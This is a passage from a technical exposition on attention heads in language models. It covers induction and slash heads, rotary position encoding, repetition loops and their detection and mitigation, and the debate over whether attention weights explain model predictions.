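Removing the top heads did much more damage than removing random ones. With the top 3% removed, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on alternating letters fell to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 79.7% when random heads were removed.

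Blocking the pattern did about as much damage as removing the heads, which is good evidence that the heads are useful here because of this pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did slightly more damage. A blocked head's attention still goes to other tokens, so it may copy irrelevant information, whereas a removed head contributes only its average output.

In one case, blocking the pattern lowered accuracy less than removing the heads did. When Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads, accuracy on word pairs with two labels fell from 99.4% to 69.4%, but it fell only to 82.2% when they blocked the pattern in those heads instead. Some of those heads probably also help with the task in some other way.

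These tasks don't require the model to repeat a text word for word. In the letter tasks, the researchers blocked only attention that involved labels, line breaks and colons, so much of the damage probably comes from the model losing information about which labels followed earlier examples. That would explain why induction heads also matter for ordinary language tasks. On a task of judging whether sentences are subjective, removing the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads cut the benefit of ten examples by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that the experiments can't rule out that other mechanisms also contribute.

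### Slash heads

A bright diagonal can appear even when the text doesn't repeat. A previous-token head produces one at offset 1 on any text. Slash heads in general concentrate their attention on one offset diagonal, and many do so whatever the tokens are.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for slash heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. They averaged the attention on each offset diagonal over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, leaving out any entry that involved the first four positions because of the attention sink. All three models had heads that averaged at least 0.1 on a diagonal with an offset between 0 and 4. A value of 0.1 is about 65 times what evenly spread attention would give in texts of that length.

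They then measured the same heads on 500 sequences of random tokens. These models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, so two random tokens at a given distance almost never match. The scores were still generally similar to or higher than those on ordinary text, and most heads kept more than half of their original score, so neither meaning nor repetition can explain these diagonals.

Cheng and colleagues trace the pattern to rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which many current models use to represent word order. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The dot product of two rotated arrows depends on the angle between them, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. With $n$ pairs, the score before softmax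 is

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_{l=1}^{n} a_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

where $\theta_l$ is the rotation speed of pair $l$. The strength $a_l$ and the starting angle $\varphi_l$ normally depend on the two tokens. But in slash heads, the queries all point in nearly the same direction, or the keys do, and often both. The strengths and starting angles are then almost the same for every pair of tokens, so the score depends mainly on distance. The head attends most to the distance at which the waves line up.

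A toy example with two waves shows how this works. Suppose the speeds are 1 and 0.5, both strengths are 1, and both waves peak at a distance of 1:

$$\text{score}(d) = \cos(d-1) + \cos\big(0.5\,(d-1)\big)$$

The score is 2 at a distance of 1, 1.42 at a distance of 2 and −0.92 at a distance of 4. Real heads have many more waves with larger strengths, which can make the peak much sharper. Cheng and colleagues turned off RoPE's rotation for a few pairs at a time, and the diagonals weakened most when those pairs were fast and least when they were slow.

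The paper describes slash heads as intrinsic to the architecture, but it may be more accurate to call them intrinsic to the trained model, because the learned matrices have to produce such uniform queries and keys. The paper also describes the induction circuit as a slash pattern at offset 1. This is true of the circuit's previous-token head, but the offset of the induction head's own diagonal changes with the period of the text.

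### Diagonals far from the main one

Slash patterns can also appear at distances that could be mistaken for a period. In the toy example, the waves nearly line up again further back, with a score of 1.88 at a distance of 14 and 1.99 at a distance of 26. Someone who saw a diagonal at offset 26 might conclude that the text repeats every 27 tokens.

*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such extra lines in Qwen3-8B and calls them "ghost" sub-diagonals. One head in the first layer attends mostly to the previous token but also gives considerable attention to tokens at other fixed distances. The lines are visible in an average over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens, so repetition in any single text is unlikely to explain them. The paper also proves that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many offsets have scores arbitrarily close to the highest one.

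To remove the extra lines, they let each pair of numbers contribute to the attention score only up to the distance at which it completes one full rotation. The lines disappeared, and Qwen3-8B's score on HELMET, a benchmark for long texts, rose from 35.7 to 40.0. Four of the five models they tested improved. This suggests that models don't need most of these distant diagonals, but the change affects every head, so the improvement may also have other causes.

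Cheng and colleagues also found weak diagonals at offsets of more than 500. One head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a line at offset 937 with an average weight of around 0.001. Evenly spread attention would give a weight of about 0.0004 there, so the line is visible mainly because they averaged over many prompts.

### Separating repetition from position

The simplest control is to run the same head on a text that doesn't repeat and measure the same diagonal. The second text should have the same length and the same opening token. For a test with four copies of 25 random tokens, the control could be 100 different random tokens. Here are three invented heads, all measured at offset 24:

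| Head | Repeated text | Non-repeating text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Head 1 responds to repetition. Head 2 attends 24 tokens back regardless of the text, so its high score on the repeated text isn't evidence of copying. Head 3 seems to do some of both.

Changing the period is another good control. If the repeated sequence grows from 25 tokens to 40, an induction head's diagonal moves from offset 24 to 39, while a slash head's diagonal stays where it was.

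Position probably doesn't badly distort published prefix-matching scores. The strong slash heads that Cheng and colleagues found have offsets below 5, far from the 24 or 49 that the usual tests measure, and the distant lines they report are much too weak to produce a score of 0.3. The control matters more when the period is short or the measured attention is weak.

### Repetition in natural text

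Ordinary text rarely repeats at a fixed interval, but pasting the same passage twice gives a known period while keeping natural wording. In another replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum did this with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. In one head of GPT2-XL, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token after its counterpart in the first.

If the text can't be changed, researchers can scan every offset for unusually high average attention. But a short copy has little effect on the average of a long diagonal. Suppose a 20-token passage reappears 300 tokens later in a text of 2,000 tokens, and an induction head gives each target 0.8 of its attention. The diagonal at offset 299 has 1,701 entries. If its other entries are zero, its average is only 0.009. Averaging over short blocks of rows makes the copy much easier to see, since the average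 over those 20 rows is 0.8. But a scan over thousands of offsets and a thousand heads will also find some high values by chance, so it needs a comparison with non-repeating text.

Small edits shift the diagonal. If the second copy has an extra token after its eighth token, the first eight tokens match tokens 300 places back, but the remaining 12 match tokens 301 places back. Offset 300 then contains the duplicate-token entries for the first part and the induction entries for the second, so a single average over that offset would mix the two kinds of attention.

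Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, use a measure that doesn't require a known period. They set $H_{ij}$ to 1 if the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ exceeds a threshold, and to 0 otherwise. The diagonal score is the share of these strong entries that have another strong entry one row down and one column to the right:

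$$s = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,H_{i+1,\,j+1}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}}$$

An isolated strong entry scores 0, and a line of three scores 2/3. The measure can therefore find short diagonals at any distance, even if an edit breaks one line into two.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this method to logic puzzles. In one example, Qwen3-8B concludes that "Gary is round" and then repeats the phrase in a running list of known facts. One head in the last layer, which they call a copy head, shows a short diagonal between the two occurrences. Their main plot merges tokens into groups of five, so it doesn't show whether the diagonal is at the duplicate-token offset or the induction offset.

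This score also doesn't distinguish attention to repeated text from attention to a fixed relative position. Heads in which every token attends to itself score highly, and the researchers' cut-off of 0.3 deliberately selects them along with repetition heads. A previous-token head would score close to 1 on any text. Leaving out offsets 0 to 4 would remove the strongest of these positional heads, but also any real repetition with a very short period.

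A more direct approach is to find the repeated tokens first and then read only the matching entries. Let $x_i$ be the token at position $i$, and let $I$ be the set of positions whose token also appears at least two places earlier. The average attention to induction targets is

$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\;\sum_{\substack{j<i-1 \\ x_j = x_i}} A_{i,\,j+1}$$

Replacing $A_{i,j+1}$ with $A_{ij}$ gives the average attention to the earlier copies themselves. Neither version requires a fixed period, and both exclude text where nothing repeats.

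Attention to an induction target may still be due to position. In "step by step", the induction target of the second "step" is "by", which is also the previous token, so a previous-token head would look like an induction head. One solution is to subtract the head's usual attention at the same distance, measured on tokens that don't match. If the head's attention to "by" is 0.80 and its usual attention to the previous token is 0.78, only 0.02 remains.

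Common words also cause false matches, since "the" may appear dozens of times without any copying. Requiring the last two or three tokens to match removes most of these and fits Scherlis's finding that induction heads match on more than one token.

Exact matching misses looser kinds of repetition. In Crosbie and Shutova's word-pair task, an induction head attended from the last part of "grape" to tokens that had followed other fruits. A low score on exact matches therefore doesn't show that a head ignores earlier patterns. Exact matching works best when a model is stuck in a loop, because the repeated text is often identical and the period can be read from the output.

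## Attention when a model gets stuck repeating

Language models sometimes fall into a loop and repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to list the 88 constellations. In one reply, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans". With its reasoning mode off, the model looped in seven of eight attempts.

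When a model gets stuck repeating a passage, its attention maps should show bright diagonals, because some heads attend to the earlier copy. But these heads could be causing the loop or just responding to it, and a diagonal that appears after a loop has started may not help predict one.

### How copying could sustain itself

The usual explanation of loops starts with induction heads. When a passage begins a second time, these heads make the model more likely to produce the token that came next in the first copy. If it does, the match grows by one token and the heads can copy again. Each completed repeat also adds another copy to attend to.

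Suppose a head gives each induction target a score of 6 and each of 1,000 other tokens a score of 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403, a single target gets 403/1,403, or 29% of the attention. With four earlier copies, the four targets together get 62% (ignoring the other tokens that each copy adds), so the head copies more strongly even though its scores haven't changed. But each target gets only 15%, so an indicator that follows one diagonal would fall by about half.

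Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, dropped towards zero when a loop began. This fits the induction-head account, but any mechanism that responds to repetition could have the same effect, so removing the heads is a better test.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, collected 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had looped, then generated them again with some attention heads switched off from the start of the loop. Switching off the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores sharply reduced loops. Switching off random heads also reduced them somewhat, and switching off more of the top heads made loops more common again.

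Doan and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of heads is responsible for the repetition. Their results support a role for induction heads, but removing the same 3% also badly damaged the model, reducing its recall of patterned examples in five classification tasks by 0.53 to 0.77. Some loops may therefore have disappeared because the model no longer worked normally, and further damage may have started loops for other reasons.

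It is also unclear which heads they removed, because the paper first describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the token that should come next, but then as attention to the previous occurrence of the current token. The second description would select duplicate-token heads.

### Prompted and spontaneous loops

Two loops with identical text can also rely on different heads. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared loops that models fall into by themselves with loops that the prompt sets up, using three Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

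In the natural condition, each model received the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and chose the most likely token at every step. The 1.4B model looped on 82% of 16,000 sentences. The copying condition used two copies of the repeated passage from each loop as the whole prompt. Both prompts led to the same repeated text, so any difference inside the model must come from what preceded that text.

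The 1.4B model's confidence was high from the first cycles with natural prompts, but with copying prompts it started low and became much higher after the second cycle. To see which heads supported the loop, Mahaut and Franzon used a learned linear map to translate each head's output into scores for the next token. They then compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with that of the most likely alternative. A positive contrast means the head's output favours continuing the loop.

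| Head in Pythia-1.4B | Natural prompts | Copying prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Peaks at the second cycle, then fades | Stays active and reaches 0.15 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Peaks at the second cycle, then declines slowly | Declines to below zero |
| Layer 8, head 12 | Settles at about 0.15 | Negative |
| Layer 10, head 2 | Never exceeds 0.05 | Reaches about 0.15 |

The first two heads contribute in both conditions, but the other two each contribute in only one. With natural prompts, most of the remaining heads also favoured the loop slightly. With copying prompts, most had contrasts close to zero, and a few opposed the loop, with values as low as −0.18.

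Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one mechanism can follow the other. In a natural loop, the shared heads became most active only once the text contained two copies, which the copying prompts provide from the start. So something else may start the loop, and the resulting repetition may then trigger copying. If so, a diagonal would appear in both kinds of loop but would not explain how the natural one began.

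The study measured what heads contribute to the output, not where they attend, so it doesn't show which of these heads have diagonal attention patterns. It also didn't remove any heads. Because the natural prompts include ordinary text that the copying prompts lack, some differences may come from the extra context rather than a separate mechanism for repetition.

The other two models provide only limited support. The 70M model relied on the same two heads in both conditions. The 6.9B model showed hints of the same differences as the 1.4B model, but the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision and advise caution about its results.

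Random sampling gives some further evidence that the conditions differ. When the prompt contained several copies and the 1.4B model sampled from its likely tokens, loops from copying prompts kept nearly the same wording, while loops from natural prompts usually continued with different words.

### Repetition neurons

Feed-forward layers also contribute to loops. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied neurons, the individual entries in these layers, in four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons whose activation increased most "repetition neurons". Most were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers.

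Setting these neurons to zero when a loop began reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Setting random neurons to zero had less effect. Hiraoka and Inui also increased the activation of repetition neurons in texts without loops, which caused many of those texts to loop. Increasing the activation of random neurons also caused many loops, so a general disturbance can be enough to start one.

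In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence after the increase and only then began copying text from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons encourage copying in general rather than promoting particular words. They can't do the copying alone, because only attention moves information between positions.

Hiraoka and Inui then compared the depths of the neurons and heads in three of the models. In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons clustered at two of the same depths as induction heads. Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no strong match, but some early clusters coincided with duplicate-token heads, which the paper calls self-finding heads. Matching depths are only weak evidence of a connection, but they suggest measuring the duplicate-token diagonal as well as the induction diagonal.

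Doan and colleagues removed repetition neurons from different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them from the last fifth of the layers reduced loops by up to 40%, but removing 250 there also lowered recall of patterned examples by 0.38 to 0.68. Removing them from the middle layers also reduced loops, and removing 250 there lowered recall by no more than 0.07. The middle layers therefore seem a better place to reduce repetition without losing useful copying.

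The researchers propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons. Removing both the top 3% of heads and 250 late-layer neurons did more damage than removing either alone, and recall fell by over 90% in three of five tasks. But if the heads worked only through those neurons, removing the heads as well should have made little difference. The result fits better with the heads and neurons contributing partly separately, unless the heads also act through repetition neurons that the researchers left in place.

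*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider literature, similarly attributes loops to heads, neurons and other internal features acting together. It describes two training methods that target copying. One excludes from the training objective tokens that induction heads could predict, and the other randomly drops attention to repeated words.

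### When one neuron is enough

Lazaridis and colleagues looked for the smallest permanent change that would stop loops in four Gemma 4 models. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output in layer 10 removed all 13 loops in the 128 runs they had used to choose that neuron. In 96 new runs, loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the change prevented five loops and caused three new ones. Replies that ended naturally also fell, from 90 to 81.

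Changing several components worked better on new runs, but the number needed varied widely. The edit to the 26B model switched off three of its experts, which are separate sub-networks.

| Gemma 4 model | Components changed | Loops before, out of 96 | Loops after, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |

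The results were strongest for E4B and 31B. In the 26B model, the selected edit did no better than random edits of the same size. Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of the prompts used to choose the edits, so it is uncertain how well the edits would work on other tasks.

The neurons that seemed most important varied from one loop to another. For loops from the same prompt, the 100 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by an average of 10% in E4B and 21% in the 31B model. These results don't support a universal loop neuron, or even a stable set of loop neurons within a model.

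In E2B, removing parts of layers 13 to 15 changed the probability of the loop token most, but edits to layers 10 and 12 worked best for stopping the loop. The same mismatch could occur in attention, so removing the head with the brightest diagonal may not be the best way to stop a loop.

### Vertical stripes

Some heads show a different pattern during loops. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, plotted the attention of selected heads in looping texts and found narrow vertical stripes, meaning that many successive tokens attended to the same few positions in the repeated text. In a loop with a period of 4 tokens, for example, the induction targets one cycle back for tokens 9, 10 and 11 are tokens 6, 7 and 8, but a head with a vertical stripe might attend to token 6 from all three.

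A stripe would barely show up in averages over offset diagonals. If 100 successive tokens each put 0.8 of their attention on the same position, those weights fall on 100 different diagonals, and each adds only 0.0008 to the average of a diagonal with 1,000 entries. The stripe would show up much better in column averages.

The plots alone don't show that vertical stripes are specific to loops. Xu and colleagues don't report how many heads have the stripes or compare those heads' attention during loops with their attention on normal text. Attention sinks, including those that form on later tokens, also produce vertical stripes. A useful control would be to check whether the stripe appears only after the repetition begins.

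Xu and colleagues also explain how loops could remain stable in models with rotary position encoding, where attention scores depend on position only through distance. Suppose a loop has a period of $P$ and the unrotated queries and keys at positions $i$ and $j$ are almost the same as those one cycle earlier. The distance between the tokens is also the same, so

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \text{score}(i-P,\,j-P)$$

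The head can therefore attend to the corresponding tokens in each cycle, and the pattern could be a diagonal or stripes $P$ positions apart. This mechanism could explain how attention keeps a loop going, but only if attention has already concentrated on the repeated text.

If a head's query changes in the same way during every cycle of the loop, its attention to a fixed earlier passage, such as the prompt, might also rise and fall with the same period. Averaging over a whole cycle would hide this pattern, so researchers would need to plot the attention for each query token separately.

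### Removing the repeated text

To break loops, Xu and colleagues' LoopGuard method deletes much of the repeated text from the model's store of keys and values. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text outside the repeated passage.

LoopGuard was tested on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, with prompts designed to cause loops. Some prompts told the model to keep drafting, correcting and expanding an interpretation. Without LoopGuard, 93.5% to 100% of runs looped, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with it. In a test comparing versions of the method, pruning the stored context throughout generation worked much less well, and 79.8% of runs still looped. The drop with LoopGuard is good evidence that access to the repeated text helps sustain a loop, although LoopGuard also removes other context.

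The scoring may favour LoopGuard. A run counted as a loop only if its text had little variety, compressed easily and came close to the limit of 2,500 tokens. LoopGuard monitors the first two to decide when to act. It also roughly halved the average output length, so an independent human check would help show whether the outputs were better.

Xu and colleagues argue that some memory-saving methods make loops worse because they keep the tokens that receive the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones. On the recursive prompts, one such method raised the loop rate from 93.5% to 99.8% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 94.7% to 100% in Llama3.2-1B. But a method that keeps only the first and most recent tokens, regardless of how much attention they receive, also raised the rate, to 97.2% and 98.4%. More than half of the increase may therefore come from having less text available.

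### Pivot tokens in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to loop. Duan and colleagues tested them on 700 arithmetic and logic tasks, with a benchmark called LoopBench. Xu and colleagues used the same name for their separate set of prompts. Some loops repeat digits and others repeat whole statements. The open reasoning models got stuck in statement loops in 4% to 45% of runs, compared with under 3% for base and instruction-tuned models.

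Statement loops often began when a model couldn't solve a problem but kept starting new attempts with words such as "But" and "Wait". Duan and colleagues measured how much attention these pivot tokens gave to earlier copies of the same word, excluding attention sinks and the most recent 128 tokens. They compared 50 looping texts with 50 normal ones in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Both the number of pivot tokens and the share of attention they gave to earlier copies were highest just before the text began to repeat word for word.

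They conclude that this shift in attention drives the loops, but the shift could also result from the larger number of pivot tokens. Comparing attention densities would separate the two explanations. To test whether attention triggers the loop, researchers would need to reduce attention to earlier pivot tokens and see whether the loop still forms.

Duan and colleagues found that once a loop begins, attention concentrates on the sinks and the most recent tokens, and repeated text receives a growing share. They argue that this feedback makes loops hard to escape. However, the amount of repeated text also grows with every cycle, so its share of attention would rise even if attention were spread evenly.

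The models also began repeating ideas before they repeated exact words. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal vectors and found that a model could cycle through the same groups while changing its wording. An indicator that matches exact tokens would miss this stage, although some attention heads might attend to the earlier sentence.

### Which signals gave early warning

Duan and colleagues based their early warning on internal vectors, not attention weights. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish looping sentences from normal ones, then used it to give each new sentence a score $x_i$. Because a single high score might be noise, they kept a running total:

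$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal text. If $r$ is 0.2 and three sentences score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the total rises to 0.3, 0.7 and then 0.9. The method raises an alarm only if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

In eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began repeating word for word. Warnings came an average of 37 to 51 sentences ahead, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. False alarms occurred in 24% to 34% of normal runs. When the method did not require several sentences above the threshold, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to 40% to 62%.

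These error rates would be a problem where loops are rare. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the method detected 76% of looping runs and raised false alarms on 28% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 runs looped, it would catch 38 of them but raise 266 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be correct. The method might be good enough to trigger a lightweight check, but not to stop the model automatically.

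Other detectors wait until the text is already repeating.

| Source | What the detector uses | When it works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Internal vectors | Before word-for-word repetition | Caught 64–76% of loops, with false alarms in 24–34% of normal runs |
| Xu and colleagues | Variety and compressibility of recent text, and the model's confidence | During the loop | With pruning, reduced the loop rate from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7% |
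| Lazaridis and colleagues | Repeated tokens or lines in the output | After generation | 88% of flagged outputs were loops, and it found 82% of loops identified by people |

Xu and colleagues found that combining signals reduced looping. When LoopGuard relied only on the model's confidence, 35.4% of runs still looped, compared with 1.3% for the full method. High confidence can also occur in normal text with a predictable format.

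None of the three detectors uses attention weights. Attention measurements helped researchers describe loops, but these studies don't show that a diagonal, a stripe or attention to pivot tokens can reliably predict them.

### One token repeated many times

In the extreme case, the input is a single token repeated. Every earlier token is then a copy of the current one, and almost every position is also an induction target. Attention along any diagonal could therefore come from a duplicate-token head, an induction head or a head that attends by position.

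Such sequences also affect attention sinks. In Llama models, the first token normally stands out because it is the only one whose value vector stays unmixed. But if every token is the same and the model encodes position only by rotating queries and keys, every token starts with the same value vector $v$ in a given head. The head's output at any position $i$ is then

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v = v$$

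because the attention weights sum to one. It doesn't matter where the head attends. The feed-forward part also receives the same vector at every position, so the positions remain identical in the next layer and in all the layers after it. The process that normally marks the first token now marks every token in the same way.

This explains why Gu and colleagues found that the sink disappeared when they gave LLaMA3-8B a single repeated token. The first position no longer has a distinctive vector to attract attention from later heads. Because the vectors are identical, the model also makes the same prediction at every position, regardless of how many copies of the token came before.

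By the same reasoning, placing one different token second would let the model distinguish the first token again, because every later token could mix the different token's value vector with the repeated token's, while the first token would remain unmixed. If the different token came 50th, the first 49 positions would remain identical to one another, so no single one of them would stand out.

In a chat, other text usually comes before the repeated token, so the match isn't exact, but a long run of repeats can come close. If 20 different tokens precede 1,000 copies of one token and a head spreads its attention evenly, the copies supply 98% of the mixture at the end. The head's output is then nearly the value vector of a single copy, which is what it would output if that token came first. The repeated tokens could then start to behave like attention sinks.

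This may help explain why models asked to repeat a word many times can stop repeating it and drift into other text. Lazaridis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yona and colleagues traced this failure to a circuit involved in attention sinks and corrected it with a targeted change to the model's activations. The failure is almost the opposite of an ordinary loop, because the model stops repeating when it should continue. But in both cases the text just before the failure is repetitive, so repetition in the attention matrix doesn't show which failure will follow.

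### What a diagonal can diagnose

A diagonal at the right offset can show that a head is attending to an earlier copy of the text, provided researchers compare it with non-repeating text and sum the attention on all earlier copies.

The output text is usually a better source than attention for deciding whether a model is looping. An induction head can't match a repeated passage until its second copy begins, and by then software can compare the tokens directly. Comparing tokens takes less memory than storing attention matrices and works with closed models.

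Neither method distinguishes mistaken repetition from useful copying, which models need to do when they quote a document or write code. Discouraging all repetition can therefore damage the output. Lazaridis and colleagues found that with a strong penalty on repeated tokens, Gemma 4 E4B began inventing commands in a Rust programming task, and 22 of 30 outputs reached the maximum length with increasingly broken code. An alarm based only on diagonals would also flag useful copying.

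A model can also be stuck without producing a diagonal. With longer output limits, the edited 26B and 31B Gemma models often generated thousands of tokens of self-correction about a fact they couldn't recall. Some eventually repeated a fixed phrase, but others kept rewording the same doubts, so the repetition had no constant period and produced no single diagonal.

Diagonals are probably most useful for choosing which heads to test once a loop has been found. Researchers could block only those heads' attention to the earlier copies and see whether the model leaves the loop. As a control, they could block the same amount of attention to other tokens. If only the first change stopped the loop, that would show the heads' attention to earlier copies was helping to sustain it. To test whether that attention also started the loop, researchers would need to block it from the beginning of the second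 copy.

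## The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights can reveal a prompt injection or copying without explaining why the model produced its output. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether the weights can also explain the output. The dispute mostly concerned small text classifiers and was partly about what "explanation" means.

### Three claims in one

Suppose a classifier decides that a film review is negative and puts most of its attention on the word "waste". Someone who says that the attention explains the decision could mean any of these:

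- "Waste" is one of the words that produced the decision.
- Only this pattern of attention would have produced the decision.
- Highlighting "waste" convinces a reader that the model had a sensible reason.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, such as whether the highlighted word "waste" really helped produce the decision. Plausibility is whether the highlighting convinces people, and a convincing explanation can be unfaithful. Exclusivity is the claim that no other attention pattern would produce the same decision. This goes beyond faithfulness, since a decision can have several sufficient causes.

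Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that is convincing but wrong about how the model reached that prediction. Such an explanation may be worse than none, because the judge will trust it.

They also give an example of why tests with users can't establish faithfulness. Software could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would reveal nothing about which words the model used. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility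 in AI explanations an ethical issue.

### Classifiers with one set of weights

Most of the models in the dispute were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward as they go. A bidirectional LSTM, the most common type in these studies, reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer with parameters $\theta$ turns the weighted sum into a probability:

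$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. Each text has only one set of weights, and all information has to pass through that weighted sum to reach the prediction. If attention weights explain the output of any model, they should do so here.

### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful attention weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They used two such measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted.

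Jain and Wallace's models sorted texts such as film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries into two classes. On other datasets, the models answered questions or decided whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, Jain and Wallace computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows averages for some of the datasets, with a range where the result differed between classes. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

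| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
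| Type of anemia in discharge summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN, questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means that two measures rank about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the LSTM on 20 Newsgroups, attention and gradients were barely related.

Most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking by importance is largely noise, which could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On every dataset except SNLI, those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

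The difference between the two kinds of model suggests that the recurrent part causes much of the problem. The vector at "waste" holds information about only that word in the simpler model, but in an LSTM it can hold information from the whole review. A large weight on that vector in an LSTM therefore doesn't show which words the information came from.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then tested whether different attention would have changed the prediction. They shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the model's output. For one negative film review, the output was 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the median change was 0.006.

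Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

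Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words are strong evidence of diabetes.

Many different sets of attention weights can give the same result. In an invented example, a classifier reads "a dull film", and the final layer gives each word's vector a score for "negative". The attention weights are 0.8 for one word and 0.1 for each of the others.

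| Model | Score of "a" | Score of "dull" | Score of "film" | Probability of "negative", attention on "dull" | Probability of "negative", attention on "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate words | 0 | 4 | 0 | 96% | 60% |
| Recurrent | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 95% | 96% |

In the recurrent model, all three vectors already encode that the review is negative, so it hardly matters which one gets the most attention. The word "dull" may still have caused the prediction by shaping all three vectors. The experiment therefore shows that the prediction didn't depend on this pattern of attention, but not that the highlighted word was unimportant.

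### Removing the most-attended items

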